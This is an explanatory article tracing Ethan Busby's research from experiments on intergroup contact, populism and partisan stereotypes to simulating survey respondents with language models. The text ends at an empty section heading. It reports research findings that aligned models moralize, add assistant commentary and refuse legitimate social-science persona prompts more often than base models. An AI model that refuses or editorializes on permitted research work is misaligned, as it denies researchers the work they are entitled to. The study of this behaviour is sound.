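# Ethan Busby: from research on political extremism to research with language models

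## Doctoral training and early research on extremism and contact between groups

Ethan Busby is a political scientist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah, who studies how democratic societies should respond to extremism. His field is political psychology, the study of how people form political attitudes and how those attitudes affect what they do. In recent years he has also worked with language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write and converse.

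Busby co-founded BYU's Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL). According to the lab's profile, *Ethan Busby*, political psychology informs the way he uses AI, and AI tools let him test theories from political psychology. His earlier research also suggests a more practical reason for working with language models. He repeatedly asked people, in one case many thousands of them, to write about politics in their own words, and a person or a program then had to read and sort the answers.

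Busby earned his first degree at Brigham Young University (BYU), then an M.A. and a Ph.D. in political science at Northwestern University. He completed the doctorate in 2018 with a dissertation titled *It's All about Who You Meet: The Political Consequences of Intergroup Experiences with Strangers*, according to Northwestern's *PhD Placements*. James Druckman chaired his committee, and Julianne Lee Merseth Cook and Reuel Rogers were the other members. Busby's first post was as an assistant professor at Clemson University, where he spent two years before returning to BYU in 2020, according to BYU's *Three Ways to Stop Taking Polarization to the Extreme* (2022).

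On his Brigham Young University faculty page, Ethan Busby says he studies three kinds of extremism, among both ordinary citizens and elites: racial extremism, partisan extremism and populism. He does not give a one-line definition of extremism there, and lists "what extremism is" among the things his research explores. In a 2022 interview with the university, he said that people can be polarized in some ways and still agree that they want democracy, and that researchers are still working out which kinds of partisan polarization harm democracy. This suggests that he does not consider strong disagreement alone to be extremism.

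Most of his early studies are experiments, and many are survey experiments, in which researchers randomly give respondents different questions, texts or tasks and compare the effects. Random assignment means that a reliable difference in the answers must come from the version, not from the kind of person who received it. The results may not hold for other people, or for the same people outside a survey.

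### Contact with strangers

Social scientists study how intergroup contact, or direct interaction between members of different social groups, affects prejudice and political attitudes. The psychologist Gordon Allport set out the classic theory in 1954, arguing that contact improves relations when people meet as equals, work together, share goals and have the approval of some authority. The evidence for it looks strong. In 2011, Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled more than 500 studies and concluded that contact reduces prejudice across many groups and settings.

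Busby (2021), in *Should You Stay Away from Strangers?*, asked whether the benefits of contact between groups extend to politics. They might not, because a person can come to like members of another group and still oppose policies meant to help them. Researchers have documented this gap many times in attitudes about race. Busby also agreed with critics of the theory that "contact" had been used too loosely, for anything from close friendship to the mere presence of a stranger. He focused on one kind of contact, short encounters with strangers, and on one of Allport's conditions, equal status.

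Busby ran the first of his four experiments with students in a laboratory at Northwestern. Trained assistants, some Black and some White, followed a script in which they gave their name, explained the survey, asked which state the student came from and named their own. The script stayed the same, but their manner varied. In the "easy" version, they used eye contact, body language and a natural rhythm to make the exchange comfortable to follow, while in the "hard" version they made it awkward. The idea was that people convey status partly through confidence and competence, so a fluent stranger seems more of an equal. Students in a control group got little more than an instruction to start.

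Among White students, the easy conversation lowered support for the other group, the opposite of what contact theory would predict if it carried over to politics. The results are in the online appendix to *Should You Stay Away From Strangers?*, where the main models cover 259 participants. On a seven-point scale, support for demonstrations in favour of protecting racial minorities was 0.56 points lower after an easy conversation than after an awkward one. It was also 0.35 points lower than in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. Support for government action to ensure fair treatment in criminal justice was 0.39 points lower in the easy group than in the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

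So the evidence that a smooth conversation does worse than an awkward one is stronger than the evidence that it does worse than almost no conversation. Support also started high, and students in the easy group still averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on criminal justice in the first period of data collection. One possible explanation comes from group threat theory, which attributes prejudice to the fear that another group will gain at the expense of one's own. A Black stranger who comes across as a confident equal may make some White people less inclined to support further help. Students with the most previous contact with Black people often showed no significant drop, though Busby warned against relying on that comparison in so small a sample.

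He then tested the limits of the result. In Wilmette, a suburb of Chicago, pollsters calling themselves Alejandro or Alejandra asked residents to take a short survey. With some residents, the pollsters spoke with an accent and said they were recent immigrants, born in Mexico and not citizens. With others, they spoke without an accent and said they were American citizens, born in the United States to American parents. The accented version lowered answers on an item about Latino influence by 0.57 points, a difference that passes only a lenient statistical test, and had no clear effect on support for affirmative action or for demonstrations. If anything, the harder encounter worsened attitudes, the reverse of the laboratory result. But there were only about 76 respondents, and the two versions differed in citizenship and family history as well as accent, so nobody can tell which of these mattered.

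For another experiment, Busby recruited 815 people online and showed each of them a profile of a supposed partner of another race for a word game. They could accept that person or ask for someone else. Those who accepted had lower racial resentment and warmer feelings toward Black people, although few people in either group mentioned race when explaining their choice. In a second session, participants watched a Black woman named Eboni introduce herself on video. In one recording she faced the camera and spoke expressively, while in the other she looked away, took five to seven long pauses and spoke in a monotone. The two recordings produced no detectable difference in political support, whether or not the viewer had accepted the partner. This result also calls for caution, because people who felt cooler toward Black people were more likely to skip the second session. The last of the four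 experiments used the same videos and added a blog post under Eboni's name, threatening in one version and harmless in the other.

Taking the four experiments together, Busby concluded that ordinary encounters can improve people's impression of the individual they meet, but do not increase political support for the group and under some conditions reduce it. Random assignment makes this more persuasive than a survey, in which tolerant people may have sought out more contact. However, the encounters were scripted and lasted only a few minutes. Busby's experiments did not test a friendship or a shared job, and studies that compare types of contact often find that longer and closer contact reduces prejudice more. His findings also do not overturn Pettigrew and Tropp's result, which is about prejudice, not policy.

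### Blame and populist language

Busby treats populism as a way of talking about politics that politicians of the left and the right can both adopt, in which a good people struggles against a conspiring elite. He began studying it with Joshua Gubler and Kirk Hawkins, two political scientists at BYU, whose department he later joined. In *Framing and Blame Attribution in Populist Rhetoric*, Busby, Gubler and Hawkins (2019) compared blaming a country's problems on people who knowingly caused them with blaming circumstances. They found that blaming people increased support for populists, and that the size of the effect depended on how populist someone's attitudes already were.

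A far larger experiment reused their method. It began in November 2018, while Busby was at Clemson, as part of a series on populism in the British newspaper *The Guardian*. Readers who had finished an online quiz could then take a survey. Ryan Carlin, Busby and colleagues posted their plan, *A Survey Experiment on Dispositional Blame, Expressions of Populism, Respondent Self-Coding* (2018), before completing any analysis, which made it harder to pick hypotheses to fit the data. The results did not appear until 2025, in *Speaking populism*, by Busby, Carlin, Hawkins and Levente Littvay.

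Each of the 18,984 participants picked the national problem that worried them most. Half then had to say which groups or individuals were most responsible for it and what should be done about them. The other half said which events or circumstances had caused it and what should be done in response. An answer counted as populist only if it mentioned both a conspiring elite and a good people. Research assistants coded 4,000 answers by hand. Hand-coding the rest would have cost too much, so the team used the coded answers to train a classifier, which coded the remaining 14,000. The classifier was an older and simpler kind of machine learning than a language model, but language models are now used for the same task of classifying short political texts by their content.

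Asking who was to blame raised the share of populist answers by 7.2 percentage points, from about 8 percent to about 15. The share rose for every problem on the list, though the increases for immigration and terrorism could be due to chance. The question made right-wing participants more populist about immigration and declining traditional values, but not about the environment, where it made left-wing participants more populist.

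The sample is large enough that the effect is hard to dismiss as noise, but its meaning is less clear. The populist version of the task asks participants who is to blame, and a powerful culprit is half of what the coders were looking for, so part of the increase may only show people answering the question. Participants had to supply the other half, praise of ordinary people, without being asked for it. The participants were also self-selected *Guardian* readers, mostly male, left-leaning and university-educated, and *Speaking populism* does not claim that they represent any country.

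The *Guardian* experiment measured whether people wrote in populist terms, not whether they would vote for a populist. *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric* (Dai and Kustov 2023) reports evidence that candidates' policy positions move votes much more than populist ideas do. The two results are compatible, but the experiment is less useful for explaining why populists win elections than the size of its sample might suggest.

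### What people think of the other party's supporters

Busby's research on partisan hostility started with how people picture ordinary Democrats and Republicans. In 2016, while still a doctoral student, he studied this with co-authors Jacob Rothschild, Adam Howat and Richard Shafranek. They asked undergraduates, workers on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs) and a nationally diverse sample to write down four words describing the supporters of each party. Some years later, Busby and his BYU colleagues used the answers to test the language model GPT-3.

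The four researchers merged each person's words into one short document and ran a structural topic model, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together into topics. They then judged for themselves what each topic was about. Some topics described the traits of the party's supporters, while others described political issues or the social groups that make up the party. They called a topic ambiguous when the right label was unclear, and later checked that a looser sorting would not have changed the main results.

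Many of the stereotypes were consistent with the parties' real make-up. The correlation between writing about traits and writing about issues and groups was minus 0.07. It would have been near minus 1 if people divided strictly into those who think in traits and those who think in issues and groups. But people who wrote mainly about traits were much more polarized than the rest. They disliked the other party more and saw greater ideological distance between the parties.

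The researchers worried that this result might depend on combining groups with issues, so they tried combining groups with traits instead. The new category was still correlated with every form of polarization they had measured, while words about issues alone were correlated with only one, a belief that the parties in Congress are far apart. The pattern is therefore fairly robust, but it is still a correlation. Thinking of Republicans or Democrats as bad people might make someone hostile, or someone who is already hostile might choose insults when a survey asks for four words.

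In *The Partisan Next Door*, Busby, Howat and colleagues (2021) added experiments to the surveys, which a causal claim requires. They distinguish people who see a party as a tribe of its own, as a coalition of other tribes, or as a vehicle for political issues. Trait-based stereotypes were again associated with the highest polarization, and they conclude that holding issue-based stereotypes reduces it. They therefore recommend "responsible partisanship", in which people calm partisan conflict by thinking of the parties' differences as differences over political priorities, without having to pretend that the parties are alike. This recommendation depends on changing how people see their neighbours for years, which is much harder than changing what they think about during an experiment.

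In his 2022 interview with Brigham Young University, Busby said that he might think his opponents "fundamentally wrong" on the issues, but that they were not a different kind of person. He added that one could make them feel heard without agreeing with them.

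## The move to Brigham Young University and the first study of simulated voters, to 2023

Busby returned to BYU in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3. The political scientists Lisa Argyle and Joshua Gubler, who went on to work with him, were already there. Argyle had joined the faculty in 2018 and studies how people talk about politics and persuade one another in everyday life, according to the Cooperative Election Study's *Associate Co-PI Lisa Argyle*. Gubler was Busby's co-author on populism. The three worked on the first study of simulated voters with the computer scientists Nancy Fulda and David Wingate and a doctoral student, Christopher Rytting. Wingate's work combines machine learning and social science, according to BYU's *David Wingate*.

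There seems to be no published first-hand account of how the group came together, but a few documents narrow down the date. Wingate's *NSF MRI*, a proposal for the US National Science Foundation to fund a machine for training language models, lists him, Fulda, Gubler, Argyle and Busby as principal investigators. The proposal is undated but cites download figures from 28 October 2021, so they cannot have finished it before then. Its core project was already titled "Harnessing Algorithmic Fidelity", after what became the study's central idea. In October 2023, Argyle told The Daily Universe, BYU's student newspaper, that the group had been working together "for several years". In BYU's *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?* (2023), Rytting said that his belief in God and the commandment to love one's neighbour had helped to bring the study about.

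The proposal's list of possible uses for such models included a cheap substitute for polls and a way for therapists to rehearse appointments with a simulated patient, but the study itself dealt only with politics in the United States.

### Many biases in one model

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Out of One, Many* that a language model has many biases at once, because it has learned from text by many kinds of people. This differs from how people often treat bias, as a single fault that makes a model, say, racist or left-leaning to some degree. If a model does have many biases, a researcher who supplies the right context should be able to draw out the attitudes of one group and then, from the same model, those of its opponents. The team posted the study as a preprint in September 2022, and the journal *Political Analysis* published it in February 2023.

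Newer models have superseded GPT-3, but the method still relies on the way it produces text. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In one of the group's examples, "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that its developers had trained it only to predict text and had not yet trained it to behave as an assistant.

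The group changed the context by writing backstories, short first-person descriptions of a person's traits. A program filled in a template with a real survey respondent's answers, producing sentences about that person's race, sex, age, party and so on. GPT-3 then completed the text. The group did this for thousands of respondents and called the simulated people a "silicon sample".

This is only useful if the simulated people resemble the real ones. The group therefore defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relations between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model's output match those in real human groups. They set four criteria for it:

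- Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones (the "social science Turing test").
- Readers can work out important parts of the backstory from the answer alone ("backward continuity").
- The answer follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- Ideas, backgrounds and behaviour go together in the model's answers as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

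Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds because, they argued, suitable statistics vary between kinds of data. They asked instead for repeated support across different sources, measures and groups. That is reasonable for a new method, but two researchers could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model had passed.

Even a model with high fidelity has a further problem, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of any country. Silicon sampling corrects for this by separating two quantities. If V is the vote and B is the backstory, then P(V|B) is the probability of a vote given a backstory, and P(B) is how common that backstory is. Multiplying the two for each backstory and adding up the results gives the vote in the whole population:

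P(V) = Σ P(V|B) × P(B), summed over all backstories B.

The group took P(V|B) from GPT-3. For P(B), they used the mix of people in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters, in place of whatever mix GPT-3 had learned from its training data.

Suppose, for example, that 30% of young people and 60% of old people support the Republicans, and a model has learned both figures correctly. If young people wrote 70% of its training text, the model's overall figure will be 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 60 = 39%. But if only 40% of the population is young, the correct figure is 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 48%, and drawing the backstories from a representative survey gives that figure.

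The correction fixes only the mix of people. If the model had wrongly learned that 45% of old people support the Republicans, the corrected figure would be 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 45 = 39%, as wrong as before. The accuracy of the corrected figure therefore depends on P(V|B), which the group's three studies set out to check.

### Describing Democrats and Republicans

For the first study, the group reused the four-word descriptions of each party's supporters that Busby and his co-authors had collected by survey in 2016. They selected 2,107 of the survey's respondents and gave GPT-3 a backstory for each. The template for the backstories was crude in places. It described anyone aged 40 to 60 as "old" and those over 60 as "very old", and left out any trait for which the survey had no answer.

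After removing refusals and unusable answers, the group had 7,675 lists, 3,592 from humans and 4,083 from GPT-3. They hired 2,873 people online to judge the lists. Each judge rated eight lists without knowing that a computer had written any of them, then guessed whether a person or a computer had written each of eight more.

The judges thought that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the GPT-3 lists. If judges could not tell the two apart, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 44% of the time, so the study gives no evidence that they could. This is the clearest result of the first study, although judges had only four words on which to base each decision.

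The judges' ratings of content were also close. They found personality traits in 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of the GPT-3 lists, and considered 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of the GPT-3 lists extreme. GPT-3's lists mentioned social groups about 8 percentage points more often, according to Argyle, Busby and colleagues in *Supplementary Materials*. The researchers stressed how similar the lists were overall, but the gap in traits matters because Busby's earlier research had linked traits to polarization. A researcher using only GPT-3's lists would have found the same main pattern but underestimated how much people write about traits.

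Judges also guessed whether each list's writer was a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. Blind guessing would be right a third of the time. For a typical list by a white Democratic woman, real or simulated, judges were right an estimated 59.5% of the time when the list was human and 52.2% when it came from GPT-3. GPT-3's lists therefore gave judges information about the party in the backstory, but less than the human lists did. For lists by independents, human or simulated, judges did 28.5 percentage points worse, which is roughly the level of blind guessing.

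### Votes in three elections

The second study used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the ANES. Each backstory contained up to ten facts about a respondent: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether they discussed politics with family and friends, how the American flag made them feel, and home state. The last two were not available for 2020. The backstory ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for".

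Here the group used the probabilities GPT-3 gave to each possible next token instead of having it write text. They added together the probabilities of tokens that meant the same candidate, so that "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican" all counted for Trump. They ignored tokens that named neither side and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. For a white, churchgoing 29-year-old man from Louisiana who was a strong Republican, the probability of a vote for Trump was 96%. For a Black, churchgoing 58-year-old man from New York who was a strong Democrat, it was 10%. When the group compared GPT-3 with the real respondents, they counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote.

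| Election | Republican vote, ANES | Republican vote, GPT-3 | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, pure independents | Same vote, everyone | Same vote, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 | 89% | 53% |

The correlations are tetrachoric, a type designed for two yes-or-no variables. The calculation assumes that each vote reflects an underlying leaning that can be stronger or weaker, and estimates how closely the two sets of leanings are related. A value of 1 means that they match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The "same vote" columns show how often GPT-3's prediction matched the vote the real person reported.

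The correlations for the whole sample are high, and the one for 2020 is striking because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so the model cannot have been repeating reports of how people voted that year. But its estimate of the overall vote share was also furthest off in 2020. Biden led Trump by 17.6 points among the ANES respondents and by 5.6 in GPT-3's figures. Argyle and colleagues considered the errors relatively small, but a pollster would consider a 12-point error in the lead large.

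GPT-3 did poorly in every year at predicting the votes of pure independents, people who lean toward neither party. In 2020, its predictions for them were little better than tossing a coin. The group replied that political scientists find these people hard to predict too, since they are the least interested in politics, the least likely to vote and the most torn between the candidates. This is a fair defence of GPT-3, but it also shows that the good results come from people who are easier to predict because their backstories already indicate how they will vote. Nearly every strong partisan votes for their own party, and GPT-3 matched 97% of them in all three years. A rule that everyone votes for their party would also do very well with such people.

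The group removed parts of the 2016 backstories to see which facts GPT-3's accuracy depended on. Party was the most useful single fact, and ideology could partly substitute for it. No single fact accounted for all of the accuracy, which suggests that the model was combining several of them. Adding other facts, such as home state, made the predictions slightly worse.

High agreement within a group can also be misleading. For the 2012 election, GPT-3 matched the reported vote of 97% of Black respondents, but nearly all of them voted for Obama, so a program that always answered "Obama" would also have scored very well. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31 for this group, where 1 is perfect agreement. Argyle and colleagues caution in their supplement that kappa itself becomes unreliable when almost everyone votes the same way, so neither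 figure shows how well GPT-3 would identify the few Black voters who chose Romney.

### Links between survey answers

Choosing between two candidates is a simple task, and surveys mostly cover other topics, so for the third study the group turned twelve items from the 2016 ANES into a mock interview. They filled in a respondent's real answers to eleven items and had GPT-3 supply the twelfth, repeating this for each item in turn. With 4,270 respondents, this came to more than 50,000 interviews. The main analysis covers the 1,781 people for whom both the survey and GPT-3 provided a full set of valid answers.

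The group then compared how strongly each pair of answers was related, using a measure called Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (one answer fully determines the other). Among the real respondents, V was 0.47 for party and vote but only 0.04 for gender and churchgoing. GPT-3's values were on average just 0.026 lower than the human ones.

That average makes the match look closer than it was, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The differences for individual pairs ranged from −0.17 to 0.24. When GPT-3 predicted whether someone discussed politics, its answers had a V of 0.16 with that person's interest in politics, compared with 0.40 in the survey. When it predicted whether someone went to church, the V with ideology was 0.07, compared with 0.28 in the survey. GPT-3 reproduced the broad pattern, with party, ideology and vote closely tied together, but it missed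 some links that a political scientist would care about.

Cramér's V also has no direction, so it would be just as high for party and vote if every Republican had voted for Clinton and every Democrat for Trump. The second study makes such a reversal very unlikely for votes, but not for the other pairs. V also doesn't measure whether each answer is as common in GPT-3's responses as in the real ones, and GPT-3 did badly on this. The real respondents' average age was 50, but GPT-3's answers to the age question averaged 35.5. About half of its answers on the presidential vote were "someone else", compared with about a tenth of the real ones. Around 20% of the respondents had a graduate degree, but GPT-3 gave that answer 0.2% of the time.

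Part of the reason may be a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The group used 0.7, which somewhat favours likely answers. At a temperature close to zero, where GPT-3 almost always gives its most probable answer, it identified every respondent as white. A simulated population can therefore leave out minorities even when each individual answer is a sensible guess.

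In this third study, the group deliberately did not check whether GPT-3 gave the right answer for each person. They argued that both human and simulated answers vary, so even two samples with the same overall distribution would not match person by person. Suppose 60 of 100 people vote Republican, and a program labels 60 of the 100 as Republican voters at random. It gets the group's total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 of the individuals (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40). GPT-3 did much better than this in the second study, mostly with people whose party made their vote easy to predict. But good results for a group are no reason to trust a prediction about one person, and Argyle and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a particular individual.

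### Assisting surveys or replacing them

The group also tried GPT-3 on the more modest task of sorting political texts into categories, work done by research assistants that had long slowed Busby's research. *Towards Coding Social Science Datasets with Language Models* (2023) reported that GPT-3 could match typical human coders on several kinds of text. It could work from a few examples, far fewer than the older classifier in the *Guardian* study had needed. Coding also carries less risk than simulating respondents, because real people wrote the texts and a researcher can check a sample of the results by hand.

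There was less agreement, even within the group, about how far simulated respondents could stand in for real ones. Generating the word lists for the first study cost only $29, so the obvious use of the method was to try out questions before paying people to answer them. In March 2023, Busby told BYU that AI could help researchers test their surveys and messages in advance. He said that it was "about augmenting our ability rather than replacing it", and that simulated people should not replace surveys of real ones.

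*Out of One, Many* goes somewhat further, arguing that models with enough fidelity can be useful "prior to or in the absence of human data". In The Daily Universe's *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes*, Wingate said the group was working to find out how far models could replace people in surveys, which might help with taboo subjects such as racism. Argyle, who was more doubtful, did not know how GPT-3 would perform outside national American elections and did not expect major polling firms to switch to purely synthetic polls.

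Busby's position fits the evidence better than the idea of doing without human data. The group could measure GPT-3's fidelity only because they already had the human answers. If nobody has surveyed people on a question, there is nothing to compare the simulated answers with, and good results on presidential votes are weak evidence of how well a model would simulate, say, attitudes to a policy announced last week. Researchers tested this kind of use much more severely from 2024 on.

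If the method works, people could also misuse it. Argyle and colleagues warned that someone could use models that imitate particular groups to target those groups with misinformation, manipulation or fraud. They expected private actors to try this regardless of what academics did, and argued for open research into the models as a way to recognize and prevent abuse. Busby said that academics and other experts needed to work together to set ethical limits on surveying simulated people.

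## Criticism of simulated respondents and the effects of alignment training, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, a much harsher test of silicon sampling appeared in *Political Analysis*, the journal that had published *Out of One, Many*. James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton and three other political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas that matched 7,530 real respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES. They asked each persona to rate 16 groups, including the two parties, Muslims, immigrants and women, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They simulated 30 people for every real one, which produced about 3.6 million ratings.

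Bisbee and his co-authors considered this an easy test, because the model was strongest on American politics and had been trained on text written after both surveys. It did reasonably well on overall averages. All fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups came out in much the same order from cold to warm. But one standard deviation is a loose standard here, because people's ratings vary so much that an average could be about 20 points off and still meet it.

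The simulated people were also too alike, especially in their feelings about racial and religious groups, and too hostile toward the other political side. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more, and conservatives less, than real Democrats did. Errors of this kind reached 10 or 20 points.

The lack of variety is a problem even for the modest use Busby had recommended in 2023, testing surveys in advance. The number of people a survey needs grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the effect size. Bisbee's team calculated this number for a survey to detect whether partisan hostility had risen since 2012. In the ANES, the effect was 7.8 points and the standard deviation 31.4, so the squared ratio is about 16. ChatGPT's figures were 12.5 and 16.1, which give about 1.7. A 99% chance of detecting the change would require 33 people based on ChatGPT's figures, but about 300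 based on the ANES figures. A researcher who recruited 33 would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the actual change.

Bisbee's team then estimated how each trait, such as age or race, was related to each rating, holding the other traits constant. In 48% of cases the simulated relationship differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those it had the opposite direction. This is the most serious finding for the BYU group because its definition of algorithmic fidelity depends on such relationships. The measure in the group's third study could not have detected these reversals.

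Errors also grew sharply for politically charged groups when the personas left out party and ideology. More worryingly, the same prompt produced different answers in April and July 2023, with the coldest ratings becoming warmer by July. OpenAI had updated the model on 25 June. Nobody outside the company could say why the ratings had changed, though Bisbee's team suspected that training on human feedback had stopped the model from expressing the strongest dislike.

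### From base models to aligned models

The BYU group's reply focuses on alignment training. GPT-3 was a base model, while ChatGPT had gone through a good deal of this training. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025), Lyman, Hepner and colleagues argued that this difference helps explain why some researchers simulate attitudes successfully and others do not. Alex Lyman is a doctoral student in computer science at BYU, and Busby was the corresponding author.

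A base model picks up the insults and falsehoods in its training text, because developers filter that text only lightly. Developers then align it, usually in several steps:

- In **instruction tuning**, the model trains on many pairs of instructions and good responses. A base model that receives an instruction may simply write more instructions, and this step teaches it to carry them out.
- In **refusal training**, developers add offensive or dangerous requests to those examples, each paired with a refusal.
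- In **learning from human preferences**, the model writes several answers to the same request and an evaluator, usually a person, says which is better. Training then shifts the model towards the preferred kind of answer.

Developers use alignment training to make models helpful, honest and harmless, which makes sense for a product that millions of people use. But a political scientist who studies prejudice needs a simulated population that reproduces it. If 30% of a population dislikes a minority, a simulation in which nobody does is wrong, even though the result looks like good news. Harmlessness can also conflict with honesty. Lyman and colleagues quote guidance from a benchmark for toxic language that models should be cautious about statistics on unemployment among Black Americans, even when they are correct.

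### Dislike that aligned models leave out

To measure the effect, the researchers tested base and aligned versions of six open models made by Google, Meta and Mistral AI. Each prompt described a person who belonged to one group and liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group of the same type, such as a Republican who dislikes Democrats. The model had to write what that person would say when asked for an opinion. The groups covered gender, race, religion, sexuality and party, with favourite colour as a harmless comparison. There were 450 prompts, so the 12 models produced 5,400 completions.

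GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, coded the completions by answering seven yes-or-no questions about each. Three people coded 450 items as a check. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several coders, was 0.75 among the three people and only slightly lower, at 0.73, with GPT-4o included.

When the base and aligned versions received identical prompts, about 1% of the base completions moralized, compared with about 40% of the aligned ones. One aligned model, given a persona who liked Asian people, responded with a warning about stereotypes. Around two-thirds of the aligned completions included remarks from the standpoint of an AI assistant, compared with less than 1% of the base completions.

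The group then asked the aligned models to finish the sentence "without editorializing or responding as an AI assistant". This cut the assistant remarks to almost a quarter of completions, but refusals became more common. Base models refused 2% of the time and aligned models up to ten times as often. Lyman and colleagues suggest that a model refuses instead when it is told not to comment.

They gave the aligned models these fuller instructions when comparing content. About a third of the base completions included something negative about the target group, the same as the share of prompts that specified dislike, compared with 9% of the aligned completions. Base completions matched the attitude in the prompt nearly 80% of the time, and aligned ones nearly 20 percentage points less often. Most of this gap came from the prompts about dislike. The two kinds of model behaved similarly when the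 persona liked the other group, and the aligned models did slightly better when the question was about cargo shorts. Alignment had made the models bad at playing people who dislike a social group, but not at playing a part in general.

This is good evidence that an aligned model can hide prejudice, but it is not evidence that base models portray prejudice accurately. The first study had no human answers to compare with, and a model can express a lot of dislike while attributing it to the wrong people or giving the wrong reasons for it. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulated groups may be flattened or caricatured, which could reinforce stereotypes.

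Alignment also does not explain everything in the earlier criticism. It could well explain why ChatGPT's ratings varied too little. But ChatGPT's simulated partisans were too hostile to the other side, and an aligned model's reluctance to express dislike should produce the opposite error. In the BYU group's results, political party was the category where alignment made almost no difference to whether a model gave an opinion or whether it stuck to the one in the prompt.

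### Partisan stereotypes again

In their second study, the group returned to the four-word descriptions from 2016. They gave all 12 models the ideology, party, social and economic status, age and gender of 1,322 of the original respondents, and asked for one list about Democrats and one about Republicans.

Refusals fell to less than 0.1%, although the topic was still stereotypes. Most of the problems this time were with the base models. Five of the six wrote four words and then kept going, and in one case the response repeated a sentence about the person's background until it reached the length limit. The sixth, the smaller of Google's two models, usually gave a single word, and its aligned version often did too, so the group dropped both. Four of the six aligned models wrote four words and stopped. GPT-4o extracted and coded the first four words of each response from the remaining ten models.

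The aligned models were closer to the human answers in some ways, and the base models were closer in others. The aligned models used fewer words about social groups, which brought them nearer to the real respondents, and their lists made it easier to tell which party the simulated writer supported, as human lists do. Their tone was too positive, whereas the base models' had been too negative. Alignment also made the lists less extreme, which moved them further from the human ones.

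Real respondents used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats, and so did the base models. The gap was much smaller in the aligned models. This may be desirable in a chatbot, but a researcher who relied on the aligned models would conclude that Americans describe the two parties much more even-handedly than they do.

Lyman and colleagues concluded that researchers who want to simulate a population should test several models on their own task and compare the results with at least a small human sample. They acknowledged that both kinds of model matched human answers only to a limited extent, and that their results gave only limited support to silicon sampling with these models and prompts. They had chosen the prompts to make the models comparable, not to get the best results from any of them, so a better match may well be possible. Still, this replication of one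 of the method's first successes went noticeably less well than the original.

### Deciding when a model has failed

If a different prompt might always have worked, it is hard to know what a failure means. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, took up this problem and listed four possible causes:

- No language model can do the task.
- This model cannot do it, but another could.
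- The model could do it, but alignment gets in the way.
- The model could do it, but the researcher's prompt or settings do not bring the ability out.

Each cause has a different remedy, so a researcher who misidentifies the cause may abandon a useful tool because of a bad prompt, or spend months rewriting a prompt for a task that language models cannot do. The first cause, an incapacity shared by all language models, is especially hard to establish. The examples that Argyle and colleagues gave in 2025 included complex reasoning and counting the letter R in "strawberry", and neither would be a good example now.

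They also point out that one success shows that a model can do something, while one failure does not show that it can't. That is logically right, but it makes silicon sampling difficult to refute, since a defender can always propose another prompt. It also gives researchers a reason to keep changing the prompt until the simulated answers happen to match the human ones, and such a match is weak evidence of how the model will do on a new question.

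Their guidelines go some way towards preventing this. Before a study starts, researchers should state what they want to draw conclusions about and set a standard that the model has to meet. They should then register in advance either evidence that a particular model and prompt already meet it, or the procedure by which they will choose them. Afterwards, they should:

- state early in the article what the conclusions are about;
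- show that the model did its task properly in the study itself;
- report the exact model, dates, means of access, settings and prompts;
- summarize the other models and prompts they tried.

Setting the standard in advance is the most important of these, because *Out of One, Many* set no thresholds. The guidelines still let each team choose its own threshold, but a team that has published its choice cannot lower it unnoticed.

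*Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* also offers an explanation for the dispute with Bisbee's team. A simulation might aim to reproduce an average, the spread of answers, a relationship between variables, or one person's views, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. By this account, the BYU group had looked mainly at averages and relationships, and Bisbee's team at spread. This is only partly true, because Bisbee's team also tested relationships, and nearly half of them came out significantly different.

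The same argument also limits what anyone can conclude from the group's own successes. Argyle and colleagues say that every study using a language model needs its own validation, and that researchers cannot prove the method once and then cite the proof, as political scientists usually do with statistical methods.

Busby, Argyle and Gubler have tried to get other political scientists to agree on standards. They organized a working group on validation at the American Political Science Association's September 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the association. The Social Science and AI Lab's *SPSA 2026* (2026) describes a roundtable in New Orleans in January 2026 that continued the discussion. Both sessions covered disclosure of AI use, replication, benchmarks for particular tasks and the choice of model.

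Some months later there was still no common standard, which Argyle, Busby and Gubler described in *AI All The Way Down* as a threat to the value of AI-assisted research. They worry in particular about using one model to judge another, which they acknowledge having done themselves, because someone then has to check the judging model. The three human coders in the alignment study are an example of the kind of check they want, because people do the final checking.

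### Tests with newer models

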